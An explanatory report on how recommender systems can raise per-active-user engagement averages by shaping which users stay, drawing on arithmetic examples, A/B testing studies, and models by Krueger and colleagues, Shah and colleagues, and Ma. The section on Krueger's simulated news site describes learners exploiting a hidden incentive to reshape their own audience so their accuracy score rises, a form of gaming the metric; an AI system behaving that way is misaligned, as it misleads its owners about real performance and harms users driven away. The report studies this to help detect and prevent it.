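# Recommender systems that raise average engagement by shaping which users stay

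## How an average can rise when users leave

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user of a service sees, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed, or the songs in a playlist. The companies that run these systems change them constantly and judge each change by measures of user behaviour. Many of these measures are averages over the people using the service at the time, such as hours or clicks per user. An average like this depends on both how much each person uses the service and who is using it, so a recommender can raise the average by influencing which people stay.

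Researchers have used simulations, mathematical models, platform data and field experiments to study whether recommender systems can raise average engagement by shaping which users stay. Their work bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that an incentive to lose certain users exists, that a learning system would learn to exploit it, and that some real platform has gained this way. Simple arithmetic is enough to establish the first claim, but the other two require empirical evidence.

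### What a recommender ranks by and what a platform measures

When a user opens a feed, the system takes a pool of candidate items and predicts, for each one, how likely this user is to click it, like it or comment on it. It combines the predictions into a single score and puts the highest-scoring items first. In its simplest form the score is

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

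where each P is a predicted probability and each weight w reflects how much the designers value that action. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a weighted sum like this as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, to which platforms often add hundreds of further terms. Their paper grew out of a workshop with practitioners from seven large platforms.

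Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, likes and hours. Satisfaction is a user's own judgement of the experience, which a platform learns mainly by asking. The two can differ. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users about their first ten tweets under the platform's engagement-based ranking and their first ten in reverse-chronological order. Users were only slightly more likely to want the ranked tweets (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations), and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones.

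Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop surveyed users about single items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Several had built models to predict the answers, although one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Surveys about the service as a whole are less sensitive, because few ranking changes move the results enough to detect. When Facebook began to rank by what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% in a 2018 test.

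A user who stops using the service has churned, which in practice means they haven't visited for some set period. The opposite of churn is retention. An active user is someone who has used the service within a given window, usually a day, a week or a month. A per-active-user average, such as hours of use, is the total for those users divided by the number of them. When a user churns, their hours are no longer included in the total and the count falls by one.

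### One hundred users

In an example invented for this report, a service has 100 users. Sixty are easy to please and use it for 10 hours a week each, while the other 40 are hard to please and use it for 2. Together they use it for 680 hours a week, an average of 6.8 hours per user.

The recommender then starts to favour items with broad appeal. The easy users find the selection a little duller and drop to 9 hours. Thirty of the hard-to-please users no longer find what they came for and leave, while the other ten still use the service for 2 hours. The remaining 70 people use it for 560 hours in total, so the average rises by 1.2 hours, or 18%, to 8.0. Total use has fallen by 18%, and nobody who stayed uses the service more than before.

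To see where the 1.2 hours come from, look at what the 70 stayers were doing before the change. They used the service for 620 hours, an average of 8.86. Write A₀ and A₁ for the average over all active users before and after, and S₀ and S₁ for the average over the stayers alone before and after. With no newcomers, A₁ equals S₁, and

A₁ − A₀ = (S₀ − A₀) + (S₁ − S₀)

The selection effect, S₀ − A₀, is the part of the change that comes from a change in who is counted. Here it is 8.86 − 6.8 = +2.06. The within-user effect, S₁ − S₀, is the part that comes from changes in the same people. Here it is 8.0 − 8.86 = −0.86. The average rose because the selection effect was larger than the within-user decline.

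The selection effect also equals the share of users who leave multiplied by the gap between the stayers' old average and the leavers' old average, here 0.3 × (8.86 − 2). It is larger when more users leave and when those users used the service less. It is negative if the leavers were heavier users than the stayers. The effect can offset a large drop in use among those who stay. In the example, the easy users could have dropped to 7.6 hours, a loss of almost a quarter, before the overall average fell back to 6.8.

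Newcomers add a third term, A₁ − S₁, which equals their share of the new population multiplied by the gap between their average and that of the stayers. Suppose ten people join and use the service 12 hours a week. Total use returns to 680 hours, spread over 80 people, and the average rises to 8.5. The newcomer term is one eighth of 12 − 8, or +0.5. This effect can mislead a company even when its product has not changed anyone's behavior. The training firm GoPractice gives the example of an app whose time per active user rose after an update. An app store had featured the app on the same day, and new users tended to spend more time in it than old ones. Within weeks, the figure returned to its earlier level.

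A recommender can raise a per-active-user average by serving people better, by changing what they want (a preference shift), or by losing people who use the service little. The first two both appear in the within-user effect, and usage logs alone cannot separate them, because an extra hour of viewing looks the same whether the system found better videos or gave the viewer a taste for the videos it had. The third appears in the selection effect. In this report, "population shaping" means a recommender's influence on who joins, stays or leaves. The term does not imply intent, since the designers in the example may simply have thought that broad appeal was a good idea.

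### The same departure on different scales

How bad it looks when users leave depends on the measure. Suppose a survey at first finds all 60 easy users satisfied and all 40 hard-to-please users dissatisfied, and the duller selection then makes six of the easy users dissatisfied.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect of one hard-to-please user leaving, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 100 | 70 | −1 |
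| Total hours a week | 680 | 560 | −2 |
| Hours per active user | 6.8 | 8.0 | +0.05 |
| Share satisfied among those present | 60% | 77% | +0.6 points |
| Hours per original user | 6.8 | 5.6 | −0.02 |

When a light user leaves, total engagement falls by the little that user contributed, but the average over active users rises. The satisfaction score also rises, because the survey no longer reaches people who were unhappy enough to leave. In this example it rises by 17 points even though six people have become less satisfied. Switching from engagement to satisfaction therefore does not remove the selection effect. Dividing by the original 100 users removes it, because those who left still count as zeros.

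Jin and Ba (2021), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, consider software sold by contract, where experimenters assign each contract to one version and compare revenue per user. A bad version that drives some users away can raise this average, because the users who remain are probably the most active. Jin and Ba advise testing the number of active users separately and, if it has changed, analyzing the ratio's numerator and denominator separately. They present this as a warning about interpreting the metric and don't report a measured case.

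In *How to Measure Your App*, Xie, Xu and colleagues at Snap (2020) address a related problem in measuring app performance. When a new version changes how much people use the app, it also changes who supplies the measurements, which biases the comparison between versions. They correct for this by filling in or matching the missing values.

*Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) provides broader but less direct evidence that ratios mislead. Jeunen and Ustimenko examined metrics from 153 experiments on ShareChat and Moj, two short-video platforms with over 160 million monthly users each. Ratio metrics, including retained users divided by active users, typically gave statistically significant results in the opposite direction from the platform's long-term goal. But the mechanism they describe is the reverse of the 100-user case. Likes and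 video plays both rise, which is welcome, but plays rise by more, so likes per play falls.

### Platforms want more users

A company that sells advertising or subscriptions earns from totals, so no sensible owner would give up 18% of all use for a better average. Much of what is known about the industry supports this objection. Cunningham and colleagues list daily active users and revenue among the typical top-level goals of platforms. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports experiments at Pinterest that track time spent, the rates at which people save or download items, and daily, weekly and monthly counts of active users, which fall when users leave.

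Ranking by predicted engagement also tends to retain users. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to stay. A claim that a platform gained by losing users therefore needs evidence.

The objection is about what owners want, but platforms make many decisions at lower levels, using other metrics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something. The highest is company goals, such as daily active users. Next are team goals, which each team measures over 6 to 12 months against users who did not get its new features. Below those are launch decisions, which rest on one- or two-week tests that measure numbers such as clicks and impressions. The lowest is the ranking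 formula itself. A user's departure counts as a loss against company goals, but it may not happen until after a two-week launch test has ended. The ranking formula does not include departures, because it scores items for someone who has already opened the app.

Senior managers also see averages. At a February 2026 trial in Los Angeles over harm to young users, the plaintiff's lawyer showed a 2022 document of "milestones" for Instagram in which average time spent rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to *Takeaways*, a CNN report (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026). The News International's *Zuckerberg denies at LA trial that 'Instagram targets kids' amid addiction claims* (2026) gives these figures as minutes per day. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Instagram's owner Meta, disputed that the milestones were goals and called them a "gut check" for management. He also said that Meta had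 moved away from its earlier time-spent goals. Those included double-digit increases that he set out in emails in 2014 and 2015, according to The Straits Times' *Meta no longer designs apps to maximise screentime*.

Average daily use can rise from 40 to 46 minutes because every user spends six more minutes a day. It can also rise by that much if one in six users, each spending 10 minutes a day, leaves and the rest don't change their use (own calculation). The court reports give no reason to think that this happened at Instagram, but they do show that an average was used to measure how the company was doing.

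An A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions, can avoid the error in the 100-user example. If the experimenters divide by everyone they assigned to each version, a user who leaves counts as zero hours, and the new recommender averages 5.6 hours against the old one's 6.8. But the test misses anyone who leaves after it ends. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that experiments typically last between three days and three months. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If we also assume that the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test catches about 28% of it. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) assumes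 that a new version leaves people's active days unchanged, on the grounds that visit patterns rarely change during an experiment, and advises analysts to check that this holds.

Short tests also under-represent light users, the group most likely to matter here, because they are less likely to visit while a test is running (*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, 2019). Suppose the easy users in the example visit daily and the hard-to-please ones visit one day a week. A three-day test would enrol all 60 easy users but only about 17 of the 40 hard-to-please ones, who would make up 22% of the sample instead of 40%. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, adds that experimenters generally compute their metrics on existing users, whose mix the new version has not yet had time to change.

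Most participants in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues did not consider it a common problem for short-run and long-run effects to have opposite signs. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. These findings are evidence against the idea that short tests routinely reward harmful changes. However, the participants acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies tend to run long tests only on their most significant changes. The Netflix comparison also does not cover departures that take longer than two months, and it does not show whether an average per active user agrees with a total.

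The participants did say that reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to signals of content quality. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including its penalties on clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with impressions up by around 0.4%. After two years it was less active than users with the normal feed. A launch decision based on the first month would have favoured the feed with more clickbait.

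## A simulated news recommender that reshapes its own audience

A per-active-user average can rise when certain users leave, but software trained on that average won't necessarily learn to drive them away. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on a simulated news site. Their recommender predicts which article each visitor will click and is scored on its average accuracy over the visits that happen. It can raise that score by predicting better or by changing the audience so that clicks become easier to predict.

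An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake and avoid the predicted crashes. Krueger and colleagues regard the shift on a news site as a form of cheating, because the owner wanted better predictions for existing readers and got different readers instead, a difference the accuracy figure doesn't show.

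The simulation separates changes in the user base (who visits) from changes in users' interests (what a given visitor clicks), and allows both at once. Machine learning researchers call the first covariate shift and the second concept shift. These correspond to population shaping and preference shift, respectively.

### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it ends up behaving that way.

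If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive away the rest. This incentive is normally hidden in a myopic recommender, which optimises only the immediate response to each recommendation, because its training doesn't connect a poor recommendation today with a missing reader next week. The incentive is revealed if engineers add a procedure that compares whole recommenders after their audiences have had time to react. The metric and the model stay the same, but the procedure can favour recommenders that lose the users who are harder to predict. Even then, a recommender may not drive users away, because working out which recommendations do so may be too hard, or changing people's interests may improve the metric more.

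Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no revealed incentive to lose users can still lose them by accident.

### One step of the simulation

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit, and a list of ten interests, one for each type of article. At every time step:

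1. One visitor arrives. Types with higher loyalty are more likely to appear, and all ten start out nearly equal.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, sees the visitor's type and puts one type of article at the top of the page. It picks at random according to its predicted click probabilities, so likelier articles get the top place more often.
3. The visitor clicks an article, usually of a type that interests them, and the network learns from the click.
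4. The loyalty of the visitor's type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. That type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales the type's interests to a fixed overall size, which shrinks its interest in everything else.

In symbols, if g is loyalty and W is interest, a visit by type x that puts article a at the top has these effects:

g(x) ← g(x) + 0.03 × W(x, a)

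W(x, a) ← W(x, a) + 0.003, followed by rescaling

The probability that the next visitor is of type x is exp(g(x)) divided by the sum of exp(g) over all ten types, where g(x) is the type's loyalty. A type that starts with a tenth of the visits and has an interest of 0.5 in the article it keeps seeing gains 0.015 in loyalty with each visit. After 100 such visits, it accounts for 33% of the traffic if its interest and the other types' loyalties haven't changed (own calculation). Because it then visits more often, its loyalty grows faster.

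The choice of top article affects later visits, by changing who comes back and what they like, but not the current click. Training a network on one click at a time therefore rewards it only for predicting that click.

The loyalty rule represents self-selection, the tendency of people to gravitate to services that suit their tastes. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality. For example, interest in the top article always rises, so nobody gets tired of a subject.

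The model also has no penalty for losing readers. Exactly one visitor arrives at each step, however many types of reader have dwindled, so total use cannot fall. On a real site, such a fall would give the owner a reason for restraint.

### Copying the best recommenders

To reveal the incentive, Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. It usually also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, but the news experiment used only the copying. Twenty networks each ran their own copy of the site, all starting with the same readers. Every ten steps, the four least accurate networks received the weights of the four most accurate. The researchers ran 20 trials with the copying and matching trials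 without it, using the same random seeds.

Each network's own training reduces its error on the current click. The copying procedure, however, compares networks after ten steps, when earlier recommendations have already changed who visits and what they click. A network that happened to favour articles that entrenched a predictable type of reader now has an easier task and a better score. Its weights replace those of a less accurate network, carrying over whatever habits produced that audience. The readers are not copied, but the copied network tends to push its new audience in the same direction. No network needs to plan this or contain a model of the audience.

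A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best average does something similar by hand. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Krueger and colleagues tested only the automated procedure.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The evidence that a learner pursued an incentive is the difference between the runs with copying and those without. The collapse alone doesn't show this, because the loyalty rule already favours whichever type is ahead.

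Faster learning alone could explain even that difference. A more accurate network shows people articles they like more, which raises loyalty faster, so any method that speeds up learning will also speed up the shift. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two sets of runs at equal accuracy. They measured the change in interests by the angle between a type's original and current interests, and the change in the user base by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The networks trained with copying caused less shift than the ordinary ones below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

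This comparison is useful but imperfect, because the shift itself contributes to accuracy. The experiment supports the claim that selection among recommenders can increase population shaping, but it doesn't separate how much of the accuracy gain came from better prediction, changed interests or a changed user base.

### Two smaller tests

A learner that doesn't exploit an incentive may be too weak to find it. To rule this out, Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on an incentive if its training revealed one. In both, the learner is supposed to do well now and ignore the future.

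In the supervised learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next prediction easier. A learner fails the test to the extent that it guesses above 0.5 for this reason.

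The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point from the next one, so constant defection earns −½ per step and constant cooperation earns 0. The experimenters set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

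Ordinary learners almost never failed either test. Learners under population-based training often did, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. Some failed even when copying happened at every step and depended on a single step's reward, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues point to a correlation between a learner's successive moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it collects the benefit of its own earlier move, making it more likely to be copied.

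The same correlation affected Q-learning, which involves no copying and estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. When Krueger and colleagues set the learner to ignore future rewards, it still cooperated around 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeats the action it currently rates best, so it mostly defects just after defecting, when rewards are low, and cooperates just after cooperating. Its value estimates therefore combine an action's own effect on reward with the effects of earlier actions.

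In the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, ten failed. All of them needed a contrived start, with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and a first round that began as if the learner had just cooperated. Without this set-up the learner always learned to defect. The result is a counterexample to the idea that ignoring future rewards guarantees short-sighted behaviour, and says little about how often the guarantee fails in practice. A recommender could make a similar error by crediting an article with clicks from an audience that its earlier choices had attracted. (A later simulation, covered under user tampering, has Q-learning change users' political opinions.)

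### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and move every learner to the next environment at each step. If there are more learners than steps between the rounds in which learners are copied, no learner returns to the same environment before its next evaluation. When a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so the sacrifice lowers the learner's own chance of being copied.

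In the unit tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen in ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learners settled on cooperation.

Context swapping failed in the news simulation. It had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The schedule does not explain the failure, since twenty learners and an interval of ten steps satisfy the condition for the method to work. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the copies of the environment stop being alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies always follow the same rules and differ only in the last move. On the news site, each copy develops its own mix of readers and interests,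 so what a network learned from one audience may be wrong for the next.

The method would also be hard to apply on a real platform, because it assumes that the copies don't influence one another, while a platform's users talk to each other and share one pool of content. Later proposals leave the recommender in place and change what it is scored on, for instance by holding the population at a reference value.

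### How far the result carries

Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment tests whether a change in training method increases a shift that is already possible. It is not evidence that real news readers behave this way, because no result could have shown that recommendations leave users unchanged.

The findings held across different settings only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the rate for the user base was higher than the rate for interests. In the main experiment these rates were 0.03 and 0.003, although they act through different formulas and are not directly comparable. Krueger and colleagues suggest that when interests change too abruptly, the networks have to keep relearning what people click and the copying has nothing stable to select. The simulation thus describes a service whose audience turns over faster than its users' tastes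 change, which may or may not be true of a given platform.

The published equations are also inconsistent with the 60% threshold. The simulation draws each click at random, and the rescaling keeps interests so small that even a perfect predictor would be right on only about 24% of visits when visitors' interests are as lopsided as possible (own calculation). The experiment must have used further scaling or a different measure of accuracy. The contrast between strong and weak learners may well still hold, but the 60% figure is not very reliable.

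No independent replication of the news experiment seems to have appeared. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, suggests trying the prisoner's dilemma test on large language models. The post contains no results, and it warns that the test evaluates learning methods, so it would be hard to interpret a failure by an already trained model that was given its goal in a prompt.

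### When satisfied users attract similar ones

Two years earlier, *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) studied an audience that changes through arrivals instead of departures. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. In the paper's model, one new visitor arrives at each step, and the platform shows them one option without knowing their tastes. If the visitor likes that kind of option, the platform earns a reward with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it earns nothing.

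Every success attracts more people with the same taste, which economists call a positive externality. The chance that the next visitor likes option a is

(Sₐ + θₐ)^α ÷ the sum of the same expression over all options

where Sₐ counts the option's past successes, θₐ is its initial popularity, and α sets the strength of the effect. Take two options with θ = 1 and α = 1. At first a visitor has an even chance of liking each one. After ten successes for option A and none for option B, 11 out of 12 visitors like A (own calculation).

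A platform that knew the success rates would do best, over a long enough period, to show everyone the option with the highest rate. It would disappoint many visitors at first, but the audience would shift until almost everyone liked that option. When α is above 1, the total loss from disappointed visitors stays bounded however long the platform runs. The loss grows with the logarithm of time when α equals 1, and faster than that when α is below 1, though still more slowly than linearly.

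Shah and colleagues' simulation uses success rates of 0.5 for the better option and 0.3 for the other. If half the visitors liked only the better option and half only the other, a platform that always guessed correctly would succeed with 40% of them. If all of them liked the better option, it would succeed with 50% (own calculation), so replacing the audience works better than perfect personalisation. As on the simulated news site, visitors arrive at a constant rate, so putting people off doesn't reduce the number who arrive.

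A platform can also end up with the wrong audience. Shah and colleagues analysed the upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method that favours options whose estimated payoff is high or still uncertain. When the algorithm shows the best option to someone who doesn't like it, the option's estimated payoff falls, and the platform misses a success that would have brought in more people who like that option. They prove that, with positive probability, the best option never earns a success, so the platform's expected loss grows in proportion to time. Population shaping can therefore lower a platform's average engagement as well as raise it, and an algorithm that ignores the effect can produce either result.

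Their solution, Balanced Exploration, always shows whichever option has the fewest successes so far. This keeps the audience mixed while the platform learns. Once every option has enough successes, the platform commits to the one that needed the fewest showings to reach that number. Shah and colleagues list "purposefully shifting the arrivals to a profit-maximizing population" as a possible benefit but caution that real audiences may forget past successes or be put off by crowding. Krueger and colleagues cite this as the closest work to their own, but with the opposite aim. In their terms, Shah and colleagues designed an algorithm to pursue the incentive.

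An audience can drift like this without any learning. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. At each step, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and members of the larger group a 50% chance. Anyone who doesn't receive one leaves, and a newcomer replaces them. Newcomers are drawn from the two groups in proportion to the groups' current sizes. After one step the smaller group has about 470 members on average, and it keeps shrinking. The share of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% towards 50% entirely through this selection effect, since neither group's chances improve (own calculations).

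## The Yelp model of A/B tests under user turnover

Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site could never lose traffic. Ma, who works at the review site Yelp, built a model in which the number of users can change. New users arrive at a constant rate, existing users leave at a rate that depends on how good their recommendations are, and the population grows or shrinks until arrivals and departures balance. In the model, an A/B test run soon after a change sometimes gives the wrong verdict on it. More reassuringly, once the population has settled, higher average recommendation quality always goes with more users. Both results are mathematical, and Ma reports no data from Yelp.

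### Four types of user

In each period one unit of new users arrives, which could stand for a million people. The recommender divides them into a high segment and a low segment using a trait it can observe, such as age or past behaviour. Users also differ in a trait it can't observe, which covers things like personality, job and wealth, and which makes them more or less likely to stay whatever their recommendations are like. Ma calls this hidden trait e. It is 3/4 for users who are inclined to stay, called loyal here, and 1/4 for those who aren't, called restless. A parameter, α, sets how often high-segment users are also loyal. In Ma's worked example α is 1/4, which makes the four combinations of segment and loyalty equally common among new users.

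Recommendation quality, q, is a number between 0 and 1, such as a click-through rate or the share of recommended films that people finish. Since the recommender can't tell loyal users from restless ones, everyone in a segment gets the same q. At the end of each period, a user churns with probability

(1 − q) × (1 − e)

Under the existing algorithm, q is 3/4 in the high segment and 1/4 in the low segment. A loyal user in the high segment therefore has a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance of leaving each period and stays for 16 periods on average. A restless user in the low segment has a 9/16 chance of leaving each period and stays for less than two periods on average.

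The system is in a steady state when arrivals balance departures for every type of user. The number of users of a given type is then its arrivals per period divided by its churn probability. For loyal users in the high segment this is 0.25 ÷ 1/16 = 4 units, and for restless users in the low segment it is 0.25 ÷ 9/16 = 0.44. The four types arrive in equal numbers, but loyal users in the high segment make up 56% of the steady-state population of 7.11 units. Average quality across that population is 0.625. The churn rate is 14.1%, because one of the 7.11 units leaves each period.

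### A change that passes its test and fails later

A developer now tries an algorithm that serves the low segment much better and the high segment slightly worse. Quality rises from 1/4 to 7/16 in the low segment and falls from 3/4 to 45/64 in the high one. Ma's test lasts one period and measures average quality and the churn rate among existing users, a quarter of whom are in the low segment. Average quality under the new algorithm is

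0.75 × 45/64 + 0.25 × 7/16 = 0.637

which is higher than 0.625, while churn falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. The developer has every reason to launch. But in the new steady state, average quality is 0.611 and the number of users is 6.86, or 3.5% below where it started. The table breaks this down by type (own calculation from Ma's formulas).

| Type of user | Churn per period, old → new | Change in users after one period | Users in steady state, old → new |
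|---|---|---|---|
| High segment, loyal | 6.3% → 7.4% | −0.047 | 4.00 → 3.37 |
| High segment, restless | 18.8% → 22.3% | −0.047 | 1.33 → 1.12 |
| Low segment, loyal | 18.8% → 14.1% | +0.063 | 1.33 → 1.78 |
| Low segment, restless | 56.3% → 42.2% | +0.063 | 0.44 → 0.59 |
| All | 14.1% → 13.6% | +0.031 | 7.11 → 6.86 |

The test counts all departures equally, but a restless user the new algorithm retains will probably leave soon anyway, while a loyal user it loses would have stayed for many more periods. For loyal users in the high segment, the average stay drops from 16 periods to 13.5. The change causes few of them to leave in any one period, so their number takes nine periods to fall halfway to its new level. The number of restless users in the low segment gets halfway to its new level in just over one period, so the gains show up before most of the losses.

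When Ma simulates a launch to everyone, the number of users rises for two periods, then declines, but stays above its old level until the seventh. Average quality falls below its old level after four periods (own calculation), so it gives an earlier warning. How long these periods last in practice depends on the service. Ma notes that Netflix's monthly billing could make its user base slow to settle.

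The A/B test is misleading only in a fairly narrow range of cases. Ma finds that a change can pass on both measures and still do lasting harm only if the low segment's proportional gain in quality is more than nine times the high segment's proportional loss. If the low segment's quality rises to 7/16, as in the example, the change passes the test if the high segment's quality stays above 0.688, but the platform gains users in the long run only if that quality stays above 0.719 (own calculation). The test therefore misleads the developer only when the high segment's quality falls between those two figures.

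Ma proves that such mistakes can happen, but evidence from industry suggests they are uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who couldn't find a single experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. They also describe a case of the slow adjustment that Ma's model predicts, but without the reversal. When YouTube diversified its home page recommendations, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect was still growing after more than four months. One exception on their list is closer to Ma's case. Games that charge players aggressively can raise revenue at first and lose it later because players leave.

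### Why average quality and user numbers rise together

Ma's Proposition 1 shows that, in steady state, a new algorithm has higher average quality than the old one if and only if it also has more users. Within the model, a platform therefore cannot raise its steady-state average quality by losing users.

Ma proves this with algebra for the four types. A shorter derivation (not Ma's) works for any number of types and shows where the result comes from. In steady state, departures equal arrivals for each type:

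users × (1 − q) × (1 − e) = arrivals

Dividing both sides by (1 − e) gives

users × (1 − q) = arrivals ÷ (1 − e)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the recommender. Adding up over all types turns the left-hand side into the total number of users multiplied by one minus their average quality, so

total users × (1 − average quality) = constant

In Ma's model the constant is 8/3, the number of users the platform would have if its recommendations were worthless. In the example, 7.11 × 0.375 = 2.67 before the change and 6.86 × 0.389 = 2.67 after it. If average quality rises, the second factor falls, so the number of users must rise.

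The agreement arises because the metric being averaged also keeps people on the service. If the recommender cut the low segment's quality to zero to drive those users away, the segment would shrink from 1.78 units to 1.33, and from 25% of users to 20%, which by itself would raise the average. But the people still in the segment would receive quality of zero, and the overall average would fall to 0.6 (own calculation). In this model, the only way to make people leave is to serve them worse, and the worse service lowers the average by more than their departure raises it.

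Proposition 1 doesn't rule out harm to the low segment, however. Suppose an algorithm cuts that segment's quality from 0.25 to 0.10 and raises the high segment's from 0.75 to 0.79. In a one-period test, average quality falls to 0.618 and churn rises to 14.3%, so the developer would probably reject the algorithm. In the long run, average quality would rise to 0.66 and the number of users by 10%, even though the low segment would lose a sixth of its members (own calculation). A segment's long-run size is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − q), so each extra point of quality retains more people where quality is already high. A platform that wants only to maximize its total number of users can therefore gain by neglecting the people it serves badly.

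### When the average rises and users leave

Hours of use behave differently from quality in Ma's model, because light users may be just as attached to a service as heavy users. Suppose one easy-to-please user and one hard-to-please user join a hypothetical service every week. The first uses it for 10 hours a week and the second for 2. Each has a 10% chance of leaving in any week, so in steady state there are ten of each, and average use is 6 hours a week.

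A new recommender then raises the hard-to-please users' weekly churn to 50% and changes nothing else. Their number falls from ten to two, because 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The average rises to (10 × 10 + 2 × 2) ÷ 12 = 8.67 hours. The number of users falls from 20 to 12, and total use falls from 120 hours to 104. The higher average is permanent because this is a steady state.

Proposition 1 fails here because hours play no part in the decision to leave. The recommender drives out the hard-to-please users without reducing the 2 hours that each contributes while present, so the average rises when they leave and doesn't fall beforehand. For the proposition to hold, a user's chance of leaving must equal one minus the metric being averaged, multiplied by something the recommender can't affect. It isn't enough that better service makes people more likely to stay. If the chance of leaving depended on the square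 of (1 − q), the number of users would depend on how unevenly the platform distributes quality as well as on its average (own derivation). The proposition also needs a fixed rate of arrivals, which would fail if disappointed users discouraged their friends from joining.

The two examples call for different checks. In Ma's example, both measures mislead at first, and a longer test corrects them. In the hours example, churn jumps from 10% to 30% in the first week, so a developer who tracks churn is warned immediately. A developer who tracks only the average sees 7 hours after one week, and a longer test makes the change look even better.

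Ma measures success by the number of users but concedes that a company seeking revenue might be willing to give up unprofitable ones. *Misadventures in experiments for growth* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) describes an imaginary music shop that attracts fans of a band whose albums it can't sell. These fans may leave annoyed, return other purchases for a refund and complain to friends. They add to the number of active users but cost the shop money, so in this case even the total number of users is a poor measure of what the owner wants.

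### Forecasting the settled population

Ma leaves open how an experimenter could predict the steady state from a short test, and whether analysing user segments separately would help. Within the model, it would. The constant in the derivation exists for each segment as well as for the whole population, so a segment's eventual size changes in inverse proportion to its churn. In Ma's example, churn in the one-period test would rise from 9.4% to 11.1% in the high segment, multiplying its eventual size by 0.84, and fall from 28.1% to 21.1% in the low segment, multiplying its eventual size by 1.33. The forecast is 4.49 + 2.37 = 6.86 units, exactly the long-run figure, even though the experimenter never observes who is loyal (own derivation). On a real platform, the forecast's accuracy would be limited by the accuracy of the churn formula.

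Segments also help when a test's participants differ from the people the owner hopes to serve. In another example from The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 80% of a new music shop's page views come from fans of electronic dance music. When the shop puts each track's tempo first in its listing, the share of page views that lead to a sale rises from 4% to 6% among these fans but falls from 4% to 1.5% among everyone else. If the results are weighted to match the wider market, where dance music accounts for 4% of sales, the estimated share for the new listing is 1.7%. This weighting makes the estimate less certain because it relies heavily on the few participants who aren't dance fans.

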